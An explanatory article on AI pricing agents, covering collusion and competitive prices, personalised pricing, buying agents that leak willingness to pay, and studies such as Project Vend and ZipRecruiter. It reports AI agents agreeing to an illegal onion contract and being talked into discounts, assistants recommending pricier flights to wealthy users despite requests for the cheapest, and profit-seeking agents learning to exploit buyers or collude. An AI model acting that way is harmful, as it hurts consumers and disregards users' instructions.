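# Pricing agents that learn to exploit individual consumers

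## Pricing agents and the goal they are given

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one. The seller gives the agent an objective, which is a quantity to maximize, usually profit. Some agents follow a rule that a person wrote, while others learn which prices earn the most.

Legislators and competition authorities have two worries about agents that learn to set prices on their own. Such an agent might learn to charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay. It might also learn to collude with rival sellers by keeping prices high. Nobody has to instruct the agent to do either. Explaining why both would be profitable requires a few terms from economics.

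### Costs, prices and what buyers gain

Suppose two shops near a railway station, A and B, sell umbrellas. Supplying one more umbrella costs a shop $1, which is its marginal cost. The margin is the price minus the marginal cost, so an umbrella sold at $4 has a margin of $3. A commuter caught in the rain outside shop A would pay up to $6, which is her willingness to pay. If she buys the umbrella for $4, she gains $2. The consumer surplus is the sum of these gains across all buyers.

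The price one shop can charge depends on the other shop's price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a two-seller example that fits the umbrella shops, in which each seller's daily sales equal 10, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. When one shop raises its price, some buyers switch and some don't, perhaps because the other shop is across the road. If both charge $4, each sells six umbrellas and makes a profit of $18. Neither gains by changing its price alone, since a shop that charges $3 or $5 while its rival stays at $4 makes only $16. So $4 is the competitive price, which economists also call the Nash price.

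The competitive price here is $4, well above the $1 cost. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses demand of the same form, and its competitive price is also strictly above marginal cost.

The monopoly price is the price a single owner of both shops would charge to maximise their joint profit. With these numbers it is $5.50. At that price, each shop sells only 4.5 umbrellas a day on average but earns $20.25.

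| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | $4.00 | $4.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Both at the monopoly price | $5.50 | $5.50 | $20.25 | $20.25 |
| A undercuts B | $4.40 | $5.50 | $22.78 | $15.30 |

The bottom row shows why high prices tend not to last. When B charges $5.50, A earns more by undercutting than by matching, unless A has reason to expect B to respond.

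### Rules, learners and prompts

A lot of pricing software does not learn. "One cent below the cheapest rival" is a complete pricing strategy, and it does not change with experience. Airlines long relied on rules of this sort. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of raising fares by 20 per cent once a flight is a quarter full. Many commercial tools also let the seller set a minimum and a maximum price. Fixed rules can interact in odd ways, but a person chose each one, and anybody with access can read it.

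A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a rule. It tries actions and repeats those that brought more reward, which the seller defines as profit. Rawat describes field experiments, begun in July 2018, in which a research team used this method to set real prices for thousands of products on Tmall, a Chinese online marketplace. The team first trained the system on demonstrations, because an untrained system's bad prices would have lost money.

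Language-model agents are newer. A language model is a system like the one behind ChatGPT, which takes text in and gives text back, and the seller steers it with a prompt, the written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built agents of this kind for simulated markets, and their design shows what such an agent has to work with. In every period the model receives:

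- a short statement of the goal, which is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run";
- the marginal cost, and some text to discourage absurdly high prices;
- the last 100 periods of its own sales and profits, along with every seller's prices;
- the plans and insights that it wrote down the period before.

The model then writes out its reasoning, leaves new notes for the next period and sets a price. It is not given a demand formula or a pricing strategy. The seller states a goal in ordinary language, and the model works out how to pursue it. Much of the commercial appeal is that the model does not need the long and costly training that a reinforcement-learning agent needs before it can set good prices.

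### How an agent learns a price

Shop A's agent, if it learns by reinforcement, goes round a loop.

1. It observes the situation. Say B charged $4 yesterday.
2. It sets a price, say $3.
3. It sees the result, which is eight sales and $16 of profit.
4. It updates its estimate of what a $3 price earns in that situation, and starts again.

Q-learning, the most common method in research on pricing agents, keeps these estimates in a table and adjusts one entry slightly after each round. The language-model agents of Fish and colleagues follow a similar loop, but the model itself stays fixed and instead receives a longer price history and new notes after each round.

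In step 2, the agent can get stuck on a price that isn't the best one. Suppose it has only ever charged $3. It earns $16 a day, and its records contain no evidence that $4 would earn $18. An agent that always picks the best price it has seen so far can keep charging $3 forever. Rawat traces this observation to a 1974 paper by the economist Michael Rothschild. The remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries a price other than the one that currently looks best, just to learn what it earns.

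Exploring prices with real customers unavoidably costs money. A seller who meets customers one at a time sees only whether each of them bought, not how much they were willing to pay. Prices far from the best one reveal the most about demand, but they also lose the most revenue. If the seller knows nothing about demand beforehand, the unavoidable loss grows with the square root of the number of customers. For 10,000 customers, it comes to roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue, or about one per cent, which is small but enough to matter to firms. In the related field of automated ad bidding, Rawat describes engineers at Meta who randomly varied their system's bids by around 5 per cent to gather data. Even this reduced performance by about half a per cent, and the company would not have accepted much more.

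The loop does not push prices up by itself. Rawat ran the two-seller example above twenty times with a pair of Q-learning agents, for 50,000 rounds each time, and they settled on $4, the competitive price. But those agents had no memory of earlier prices, so neither could base its price on the other's previous price. Agents with such a memory can use more strategies.

### Dynamic, personalised and supracompetitive prices

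People often use "algorithmic pricing" for three different things.

Dynamic prices change over time with demand or stock but are the same for everyone at a given moment. Uber, for example, raises its fares when few drivers are around (Novak, 2026, *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*). Personalised prices differ between customers for the same product at the same time, based on data about the customer. Critics and journalists in the United States often call this surveillance pricing. Novak gives the hypothetical example of a ride-hailing app that charges a passenger more because their phone battery is almost empty.

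A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause. For example, two filling stations on opposite sides of a road might both charge ten cents more than the price at which neither would gain by changing its price alone. Every driver pays the same, and the price may not change for weeks, so it is neither personalised nor particularly dynamic, but it is still too high by the standard of the umbrella table.

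These labels can overlap, and none of them is enough to show whether anyone has done wrong. A dynamic fare may be competitive, and a personalised price may be a discount. It is also hard to tell from the outside which kind of price a buyer is seeing. Two passengers who see different fares an hour apart cannot know whether the difference is due to the time or to their browsing history.

### How widely sellers use them

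Nobody has a count of the pricing agents in use, but hiring provides an indirect measure. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms which adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster. Job figures indicate who is building these systems but don't measure how many prices the systems set. The faster growth in markups could also have other causes. For example, successful firms may be more likely to invest in AI.

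Airlines are the most visible adopters. In July 2025 Delta was pricing about 3 per cent of its domestic fares with a tool from Fetcherr, an Israeli company, and planned to reach 20 per cent by the end of that year, according to Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025). Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, called it a test phase. PaxEx.Aero, an aviation site, found Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and three other airlines on Fetcherr's customer list. A year later Constantin reported that such tools were mostly raising fares on busy routes, by removing bargains that travellers used to find, but could lower fares on quiet ones.

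Sources disagree about what Delta's tool does. Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) described a long-term strategy of individualised prices. Three members of the U.S. Senate (2025) then wrote to the company, warning that fares would rise to each consumer's personal "pain point". Delta (2025) replied that it has never used personal data to set individual prices and has no plans to, that the tool works on aggregated data, and that human analysts oversee and fine-tune its recommendations. If that is right, the fares are dynamic but not personalised, and the tool is only loosely a pricing agent because people control the result. Eight plaintiffs who sued Delta in federal court in December 2026 allege otherwise, and Novak reports that the company denies their allegations. Sources also disagree about the technology. Keppo and colleagues list Delta as a user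 of generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models, while PaxEx.Aero argued that the tool looks more like ordinary machine learning.

There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory on pricing agents that are clearly language models. Keppo and colleagues say these deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale. The best-documented case is very small.

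In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, helped with the project. Claude's prompt described it as the owner of a vending machine, with the task of generating profits from it. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system.

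The agent was poor at maximising profit, and the shop lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99 per cent of its customers by one employee's estimate.

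Anthropic's second account of *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes newer models with better tools. The shop's agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research a product before quoting a price. Its quotes went up, and weeks with a negative margin mostly disappeared, but staff could still manipulate it. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful makes it set prices like a friend who wants to be nice. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (April 2026) reported that Andon Labs had since opened its own experimental shop outside the office.

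Project Vend shows that telling an agent to make a profit doesn't ensure that it will pursue profit well. If anyone did any exploiting in the first phase, it was the buyers. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one shop with unusually mischievous customers, and language models have improved a great deal since.

### What a profit goal leaves out

An episode from the second phase suggests the opposite. An engineer asked the shop's agent whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The agent was eager to do so, as was a second agent that Anthropic had installed as its manager. They were drawing up terms when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. The manager agent immediately called off the deal, even though it had a revenue target and no instructions about onions.

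A misspecified objective leaves out something its author, or society, wanted the agent to respect, such as the law or the buyer's interests. An agent can pursue such an objective exactly as written and still do harm, and people disagree about who is then at fault.

Sellers have always told their human managers to maximise profit. This seemingly innocent instruction doesn't prohibit a pricing agent from profiling customers or colluding with rivals, and both can raise profit, the only measure the agent has. In the umbrella example, Shop A earns $18 a day at the competitive price. If its agent could recognise the commuter who would pay $6, it could charge her $5.99 and leave everyone else's price alone, which would add $1.99 to profit and cut her gain from $2 to one cent. If both shops' prices drifted up to $5.50 and stayed there, each shop would earn $2.25 more a day, and every buyer would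 be worse off.

Whether an agent reaches either result also depends on the data it receives. An agent without customer data cannot charge people different prices based on who they are, which is why much of the argument over Delta concerns what data the airline passes to Fetcherr. An agent with no record of past prices cannot respond to a rival's price cut. Sellers choose what data their agents receive, and they may add customer data simply to forecast demand better.

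## Personalised pricing: how an agent learns what one customer will pay

Customer data changes one step of a pricing agent's loop. Before it sets a price, the agent now sees facts about the customer, such as a postcode, type of phone or past purchases. Computer scientists call these facts features and the agent's task a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler can only find out how well a machine pays by pulling its lever. In pricing, each price is a lever, and the features (the context) help the agent guess which price will earn the most from that customer.

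The rest of the loop stays the same, except that the agent now estimates how often customers with particular features buy at each price. It still sees only whether each customer bought, so a purchase at $8 doesn't show whether that customer would have paid $8.01 or $80.

In real shops, the price one customer sees often affects later sales, but a bandit problem assumes that it has no effect on later rounds. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item that the seller then discounted. Those who saw the deeper discounts placed 14.8 per cent fewer orders over the next 28 months. An agent that treats every sale as a separate round cannot account for such losses.

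### Two labels and two prices

Suppose an online shop sells phone chargers that cost it $2 each, and its agent can charge either $4 or $8. The shop uses its data to label each customer A or B, and the two groups are equal in size. The agent has to use sales to learn the acceptance rates in this table.

| | Accept $4 | Profit per customer at $4 | Accept $8 | Profit per customer at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
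| A customers | 90% | $1.80 | 20% | $1.20 |
| B customers | 95% | $1.90 | 70% | $4.20 |
| Everyone, without labels | 92.5% | $1.85 | 45% | $2.70 |

Without labels, the best single price is $8, which earns $2.70 per customer. With labels, the agent charges A customers $4 and B customers $8, and earns $3.00 per customer on average. It runs the same calculation for each label and gets different prices, without anyone telling it to treat B customers worse.

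A customers gain from the labels here, because their price falls from $8 to $4 and 90 per cent of them buy instead of 20 per cent. B customers pay $8 either way. Whether the labels hurt B customers depends on what the shop would have charged without them, which depends on the mix of customers. If A customers made up 80 per cent of the total, the best single price would be $4, and introducing labels would double B's price while leaving A's unchanged. The shop also has no rival in this example. A rival could undercut the $8 price, unless the two shops' agents learned not to compete for each other's customers.

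Regret is the standard measure of the revenue an agent loses while learning. If the best pricing rule earns *r* per customer, an agent's regret after *T* customers is *T* × *r* minus what the agent earned. The best rule here uses the labels and earns $3.00 per customer. An agent that ignores them and always charges $8 has an expected regret of $0.30 per customer. Its expected regret reaches $3,000 after 10,000 customers and keeps growing.

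An agent could instead try each price on 100 customers from each group, then keep the price that earned more from that group. Showing an A customer $8 instead of $4 loses $0.60 on average, and showing a B customer $4 instead of $8 loses $2.30, so the tests cost about $290 in total. The agent then has the right prices about 99 times in 100. With only ten tries per price, $8 would look better for A customers by chance about one time in six.

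More refined methods test prices while selling. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random purchase rate for each price from the range that its records make plausible. It multiplies each rate by the margin and charges the price with the higher result. While the records are thin, the draws vary a lot, so the agent tries both prices. As the records fill up, it stops charging the worse one. Rawat describes a five-week test on roughly 5,000 products at Walmart.com, in which this method raised revenue per item. That system learned about products, not individual customers, but the principle is the same.

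### How structure in demand speeds up learning

With two labels and two prices, the agent has only four numbers to learn. A real seller may have hundreds of features and dozens of prices, and the agent would run out of customers if it had to test every combination separately. Assuming that demand has some structure avoids this, because the agent can then use each sale to learn about other prices and other customers as well.

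Misra and colleagues (2019), whose work Rawat reviews, made the very mild assumption that anyone who buys at $80 would also buy at any lower price, and used it to rule out prices that could not be the best. They calibrated their model to ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting platform, with 1,000 customer segments and ten prices from $19 to $399. Their method earned 98 per cent of what a seller who knew demand from the start would have earned. In the first month it made 43 per cent more profit than a method that tests first and sells afterwards.

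A stronger assumption is that willingness to pay is a weighted sum of the customer's features plus some random variation. The agent then only has to learn the weights, and data from every customer helps, whatever their features. It can therefore set a price for someone it has never seen using what it learned from other people, which matters for privacy. Learning can stay fast even with hundreds of features if only a handful matter, even if nobody specifies which ones in advance.

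Rawat estimates that a seller who uses five features and knows the shape of the random variation in advance loses about 46 customers' worth of revenue over 10,000 customers, compared with about 100 for a seller who knows nothing about demand. If the seller doesn't know how widely customers vary, the loss rises to at least 100. These figures ignore constant factors and don't all use the same benchmark, so they show how fast losses grow and are not forecasts.

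Assuming a shape for the demand curve doesn't always help an agent earn more. Rawat simulated agents choosing among ten prices for 2,500 customers. When the best price was low, an agent that assumed a smooth, falling demand curve earned 97.5 per cent of the maximum, against 83.6 per cent for one that learned about each price separately. When the best price was high, the agent that assumed a curve earned slightly less than the other, at 95.8 per cent against 98.2.

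### What a feature can stand in for

Suppose label B marks customers who connect from an airport's wifi. Many of them have a flight to catch and a phone that is almost out of battery, so they accept a price of $8. The agent's records contain only the label, the price and a purchase rate of 70 per cent, not the reasons these customers buy.

Suppose B marks postcodes with no other electronics shop within easy reach. Some people there are poor and have no car, and accept $8 because getting to a cheaper shop would cost them more than $4. Or suppose B marks people who clicked on an advert, and A marks people who came from a price-comparison site. The B customers accept $8 because they haven't looked at other prices.

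If the purchase rates are the same, the agent sets the same price whether the customer is in a hurry, poor or inattentive, because features affect the price only through the chance of a sale. The agent needs no representation of urgency, poverty or inattention. It is therefore hard to forbid it to exploit poverty, for example, because there is no poverty field to delete. Deleting the postcode may not help much either, if delivery times or past orders carry similar information. The agent's records alone also can't show whether the $8 price wrongs the customer, since that may depend on why she accepted it.

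### How well data predict willingness to pay

Ezrachi and Stucke, in their 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, doubted that sellers could get very close to the most each person would pay. In a passage quoted in *Towards more effective consumer steering via network analysis* (2019), they argue that an algorithm has too little data on any particular customer, who may never have bought the item before. Pooling data across customers partly solves this problem, but the result is still an average. In the charger example, 30 per cent of B customers refuse the price the agent chose for them.

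Later evidence suggests that averages are good enough to be profitable. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports that Shiller (2020) found browsing histories alone highly effective for approximating customers' willingness to pay. Xie describes a field experiment from which Dubé and Misra (2023) estimated that personalised prices raise profit by 19 per cent over the best uniform price and cut total consumer surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of consumers get a lower price.

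Sellers may be able to learn what a customer will pay without testing many prices. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a large social media platform that offered users money for posting videos. The experiment covered 12.3 per cent of the platform's users for a week in August 2021, with four reward levels and a control group. A neural network learned how users with different features respond to rewards. When the researchers withheld the data for one reward level, the network predicted that level's average effect with an error of 2.25 per cent, compared with 7 to 44 per cent for rival methods. Although the experiment tested rewards rather than prices, a seller could use the same approach to estimate responses to prices it had never tested.

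Customers can resist personalised pricing by changing the information the seller receives. Rawat reviews work by Liu and colleagues (2024) on buyers who know the pricing rule and distort their features to look less willing to pay. An agent that treats those features as accurate keeps underpricing, however much data it collects. One remedy is to post random prices for a while. Buyers gain nothing from distorting their features when the price doesn't depend on them, so the agent collects the true ones.

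In practice people have to know which data matter. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) describes an online experiment in which US participants answered survey questions and a model used the answers to set each person's price for a lottery ticket. Prices were significantly lower when the questions concerned risk than when they asked for movie ratings. Participants apparently realised that their attitude to risk would affect the price, but not that their movie ratings would.

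A seller can also learn from a customer's friends. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Learning From Social Interactions*, analyse a model with two friends, each of whom the seller initially considers equally likely to have a high or a low willingness to pay. If the two often discuss the product on social media, the seller infers that their tastes probably match, so the first friend's purchase becomes evidence about the second. In the model, only buyers with a high willingness to pay try to hide the link by chatting less, and doing so can leave them worse off. The seller gains substantially from the data whether or not the buyers know about it. The model assumes rational buyers and does not show how much friends' purchases reveal in practice.

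### What a buying agent gives away

Instead of dealing with a pricing agent themselves, a growing number of customers use a buying agent, which is software that searches, compares or negotiates for them. To be useful, a buying agent needs to know something about the customer. Alavi and Nozari, who study marketing at the University of Iowa, tested whether a seller could work out customers' willingness to pay from how their buying agents shop.

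In their experiment, a buying agent discussed wireless headphones with a sales agent for up to four turns. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. All three agents were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers chose six target amounts from $50 to $500 and wrote a matching customer description for each. The $50 customer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and the $500 customer was an audiophile with an expensive home system. In a comparison condition, the buying agent received only a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers ran each target amount 60 times in each condition, for a total of 720 conversations in the main experiment.

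The main result is the slope of the estimates against the targets. A slope of 1 means the estimate rose by a dollar for every extra dollar in the target, and a slope of 0 means it didn't change with the target.

| What the buying agent received | Slope |
|---|---|
| A description of the customer | 1.00 |
| The same description, with identifying details cut from the conversation afterwards | 0.93 |
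| A description without any financial words | 0.85 |
| A secret dollar budget and no description | 0.21 |

The agent given a description had no budget to reveal, so it didn't disobey any instruction. It shopped in character, which Alavi and Nozari call role coherence. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to high prices.

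The estimates were less precise than the slope of 1.00 suggests, since only 58 per cent fell within 25 per cent of the target. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the conversations, the estimates still ranked the six customers correctly but no longer matched actual prices, and the audiophile's average rose to $1,390. The researchers also did not remove every identifying detail, since one of the published examples still contains a request for something "reasonably priced".

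A deeper problem with the targets is that the researchers invented both the customers and their limits. The experiment therefore shows that one copy of a model can recover what a description implies to another copy, but not that either can recover what a real person would pay. Alavi and Nozari argue from theory that other models should behave similarly, but they didn't test any. The experiment is better evidence that a leak exists than of how large it would be in a real shop.

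Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak, and they propose three defences, which they did not test. An intermediary could rewrite the customer's description as a generic query, the agent could vary the persona it presents between sessions, or a service could pool buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. Their own comparison suggests the cruder option of giving the agent a budget but no personal background, though it would then have less information about what to look for.

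### Promises that a buying agent can check

A seller could promise not to use what it infers about a customer. Xie's paper asks what would make such a promise believable to a buying agent. It is purely theoretical and tests no software. It compares four kinds of evidence:

- A public list price proves that nobody pays more than a certain amount. It doesn't show whether customer data determine who gets a discount.
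- A disclosure states which data the seller uses, but it is worth little unless lying is costly.
- An audit can catch a broken promise, though not with certainty and possibly only after the sale.
- An attestation uses cryptography or secure hardware to prove, before the buyer accepts, that a program the seller had committed to produced the price from declared inputs.

With the last of these, a promise not to personalise could consist of a list of permitted inputs that contains no customer data, plus proof that the program used nothing else. The proof would still depend on where the inputs came from and which version of the program ran. It also couldn't show that the pricing rule is fair, because even a valid proof wouldn't reveal whether a permitted input, such as the delivery area, tracks poverty.

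Xie distinguishes proof that the seller followed its rule, which can rule out a secret markup, from proof of what the seller's data indicated about the buyer. The latter can justify a high price by showing that the seller had good reason to expect the product to be worth a lot to this buyer.

Even fully honest agents can fail to agree on a sale if they estimate the product's value differently. Suppose the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20 per cent of the value, and the buying agent insists on exactly 20 per cent. If the seller's agent estimates the value at $100, it asks for $80. If the buying agent estimates it at $90, it will pay at most $72, so they can't trade.

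Xie also works through a numerical case in which attestation helps both sides. It leads the seller to restrain its otherwise flexible pricing and the buyer to relax its otherwise strict instructions to its agent. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of the attestation, and the buyer's net gain rises from about 0.24 to 0.56. But these gains depend mostly on the assumption that attestation raises the share of the seller's restraint that earns credit in future dealings from 20 to 100 per cent, and no data support that figure yet.

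### When the customer's own agent steers

All of this assumes that the buying agent acts in the customer's interest. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Et Tu, Brute?* with 13 language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, in about 325,000 trials. Each model acted as a personal assistant and recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes. The flights, from Denver to Chicago, cost between $91 and $883. The 32 fictional users were all called Alex and differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models could look up these traits in a profile or, in other trials, read the user's email.

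Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable results, even though the requests were identical and no seller changed any price. With full access to the user's profile, the gap between the average prices of flights recommended to wealthy and low-income users was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 for GPT-5.5. For insurance, the gaps were $284 and $122 a month. Compared with recommendations made without any personal data, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more on average and low-income users' flights $51 less.

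A gap like this may reflect good service, since a rich traveller may well prefer business class. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to them with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, while the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the dramatic evidence that assistants disregard the user's request therefore comes from one model, though even a $20 gap is hard to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest option.

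Hiding information from the assistant had mixed effects. When the researchers blocked the job field, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model put more weight on the remaining financial data. Blocking the financial field brought the gaps close to zero for most models, but the study's design made this almost inevitable. The researchers had balanced the traits so that a fictional executive was as likely to be broke as rich, which meant the models could not infer wealth from the rest of the profile. Real people's jobs and neighbourhoods are correlated with wealth, so hiding a real user's bank balance would probably achieve less.

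Limiting access to email could also backfire. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $59 with the whole inbox available, but $248 when it could open only two emails. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models that can read only a few emails go straight for the financial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97 per cent of such trials. These emails were explicit about users' finances. One wealthy user's tax message, for example, mentioned capital gains of $847,000.

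Setting a price limit, such as a flight under $200, worked better than asking for something cheap. With a limit, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception.

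## Exploitation: when a personal price wrongs the buyer

People who call personalised pricing exploitative may have any of four complaints in mind. Suppose a traveller pays $8 for a phone charger that costs the shop $2. She might object that:

- the shop took more of her surplus than it would have taken with a single price for everyone;
- the shop charged her more because of a weakness, such as urgency, confusion or loyalty;
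- the shop used data about her without her consent;
- someone else got the same charger for $4.

A buyer can have one of these complaints against a seller without having the others. If a shop secretly reads a customer's browsing history and then offers her a discount, it has used her data without consent but left her with more surplus. A lone airport kiosk that has no data on its customers and charges them all $8 still profits from their hurry.

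Critics tend to combine the complaints. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, opened an inquiry into personalised prices. A think tank welcomed it in Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork's Lindsay Owens on FTC's Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026). Owens, its president, accuses companies of using technology to make each price "the most you, personally, are willing to pay". Written out in full, the critics' argument runs roughly like this:

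1. A personalised price takes more of the buyer's surplus than a single price would.
2. The seller can charge it because the buyer is in a weak position.
3. The seller learned this from data that the buyer never agreed to let it use for pricing.
4. Other people pay less for the same thing.
5. A seller who does all this wrongs the buyer, even if the buyer accepts the price.

### Three buyers and the surplus triangle

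Economists have mostly studied the claim about surplus. Suppose three people would pay $10, $7 and $4 for an item that costs the seller $2. The seller's most profitable single price is $7, which sells two items for a total profit of $10. A price of $10 would make a profit of $8, and a price of $4 would make $6. At $7, the person who would have paid $10 gains $3, and the person who would pay $4 doesn't buy the item.

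If the seller can tell the buyers apart, the result depends on how it groups them.

| Groups | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | $7 | $10 | $3 | The $4 buyer |
| Each buyer alone | $10, $7, $4 | $15 | $0 | Nobody |
| $10 and $7 buyers together, $4 buyer alone | $7, $4 | $12 | $3 | Nobody |
| $10 buyer alone, $7 and $4 buyers together | $10, $7 | $13 | $0 | The $4 buyer |

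When the seller prices each buyer separately, it takes everything, so the critics' first premise is true in its strongest form. But if the seller only separates out the $4 buyer, nobody pays more than before and one more person gets the item, though the seller keeps the whole $2 that this extra sale creates. The last grouping is bad for everyone except the seller. All three groupings are personalised pricing, so we can't tell whether buyers lose just from knowing that prices are personalised.

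*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows exactly which splits of surplus are possible when a single seller divides its market into segments. There are only three limits. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody buys at a price above their willingness to pay. Profit can't fall below what the best single price earns, because the seller could always ignore the segments. And the two together can't exceed the total gains from trade, which are what buyers would pay minus what the items cost. In the three-buyer example, with consumer surplus *u* and profit *π*, the limits are *u* ≥ 0, *π* ≥ 10 and *u* + *π* ≤ 15.

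On a graph, these limits form a triangle whose corners are a profit of $15 with no consumer surplus, a profit of $10 with a consumer surplus of $5, and a profit of $10 with no consumer surplus. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every point in the triangle can be reached by some segmentation. Three individuals can't be grouped in enough ways to show this, so suppose there are 60 buyers of each kind, and the seller uses its data to sort them as follows.

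| Segment | $10 buyers | $7 buyers | $4 buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 15 | 60 | $200 at a price of $10, $7 or $4 |
| Y | 35 | 21 | 0 | $280 at a price of $10 or $7 |
| Z | 0 | 24 | 0 | $120 at a price of $7 |

The mix of buyers in each segment makes several prices equally profitable. Whichever the seller picks, it earns $600 in total, the same as from a single price of $7. If it picks the lowest price each time, all 180 people buy and gain $300 between them, compared with $180 at the single price. If it picks the highest, buyers gain nothing and 96 of them go without. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) says the choice between these two outcomes depends on how the seller breaks ties. Removing just one $10 buyer from segment X would break the tie there and make $4 the best price.

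The triangle theorem has held up well. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim, that a seller who picks prices at random within a segment could always get the same outcome with one fixed price per segment. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (2026) still states the theorem in full.

This result shows only what is possible, and an agent told to maximise profit won't aim for the outcome that is best for buyers. If it can identify every buyer, it will set prices that leave them no surplus. Buyers get the better outcome only if the available data happen to sort them in a way that produces it, or if someone other than the seller decides which labels the agent sees.

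### What happened at ZipRecruiter

Where buyers fall in the triangle has to be measured. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports two experiments at ZipRecruiter, the online recruiting platform. The customers were small businesses that wanted to hire, and the standard price was $99 a month.

In the first experiment, in September 2015, 7,867 new customers each saw a random price between $19 and $399. They had already answered questions about their company and the job. A model estimated from their responses to the prices how price sensitivity varied with those answers. Dubé and Misra then calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and a personal price for every customer. The personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

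The 19 per cent profit gain that Xie cites is the model's estimate of how much more profit these personal prices would earn than the $327 price. Dubé and Misra estimate that total consumer surplus would fall by 25 per cent, slightly more than Xie's figure, even though 63 per cent of customers would see a price below $327. A minority with very high predicted willingness to pay would bear the losses.

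The second experiment that autumn tested the prices on new customers. ZipRecruiter capped personal prices at $499 and compared them with uniform prices of $99 and $249. Personal prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 at the uniform price of $249. If the two policies earned the same, a gap this large would turn up by chance about seven times in 100.

| Comparison | Profit | Total consumer surplus |
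|---|---|---|
| Uncapped personal prices against $327 | +19% | −25% |
| Personal prices capped at $499 against $327 | +8% | −2% |
| Personal prices capped at $499 against $249 | +10% | −11% |

The surplus figures are all model estimates, and the 25 per cent loss is the least reliable of them. About a quarter of the uncapped prices were higher than any price the experiment had tested, so that estimate depends on extrapolating from customers' reactions to lower prices.

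The share of customers who pay less under personal pricing depends heavily on the price used for comparison. The finding that most pay less uses $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. The company settled on $249, and since the median personal price was $277, at least half of customers would have paid more under personal pricing. Every customer would have paid more than the original $99. Dubé and Misra defend $327 as the price a mature company would eventually find, which is reasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry lobby, argues that personalised pricing in practice looks much like discounts for price-sensitive customers, but that also depends on the price against which the discounts are measured.

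Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if the company could use only some of its data. In all 62 combinations of customer features they tested, customers had less total surplus than at the $327 price. But customers did slightly better when the company used all the features than when it used only certain subsets, so a rule that removes one kind of data could make buyers worse off.

It matters which buyers lose, as well as how much they lose. Small companies with part-time staff tended to get lower prices, while larger ones with generous employee benefits tended to pay more. The uncapped personal prices score higher than the $327 price on a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to customers with little surplus. We don't know whether the same pattern would hold for households buying groceries.

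### When sellers compete

The surplus triangle and the ZipRecruiter study both concern a seller with no rival. A rival limits how much a seller can charge each customer. Suppose two shops each spend $2 to supply an item, and a customer values shop A's version at $10 and shop B's at $7. If both shops know this, B will go as low as $2 to win her, which would give her a gain of $5. A has to offer her at least the same gain to keep her, so it can charge at most $5. Without B, it could charge her $10.

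Single prices weaken this kind of competition. B might not cut its price to $2 for everybody just to win A's keenest customers, since it would lose its margin on its own customers. With personal prices, B can offer $2 only to A's keenest customers.

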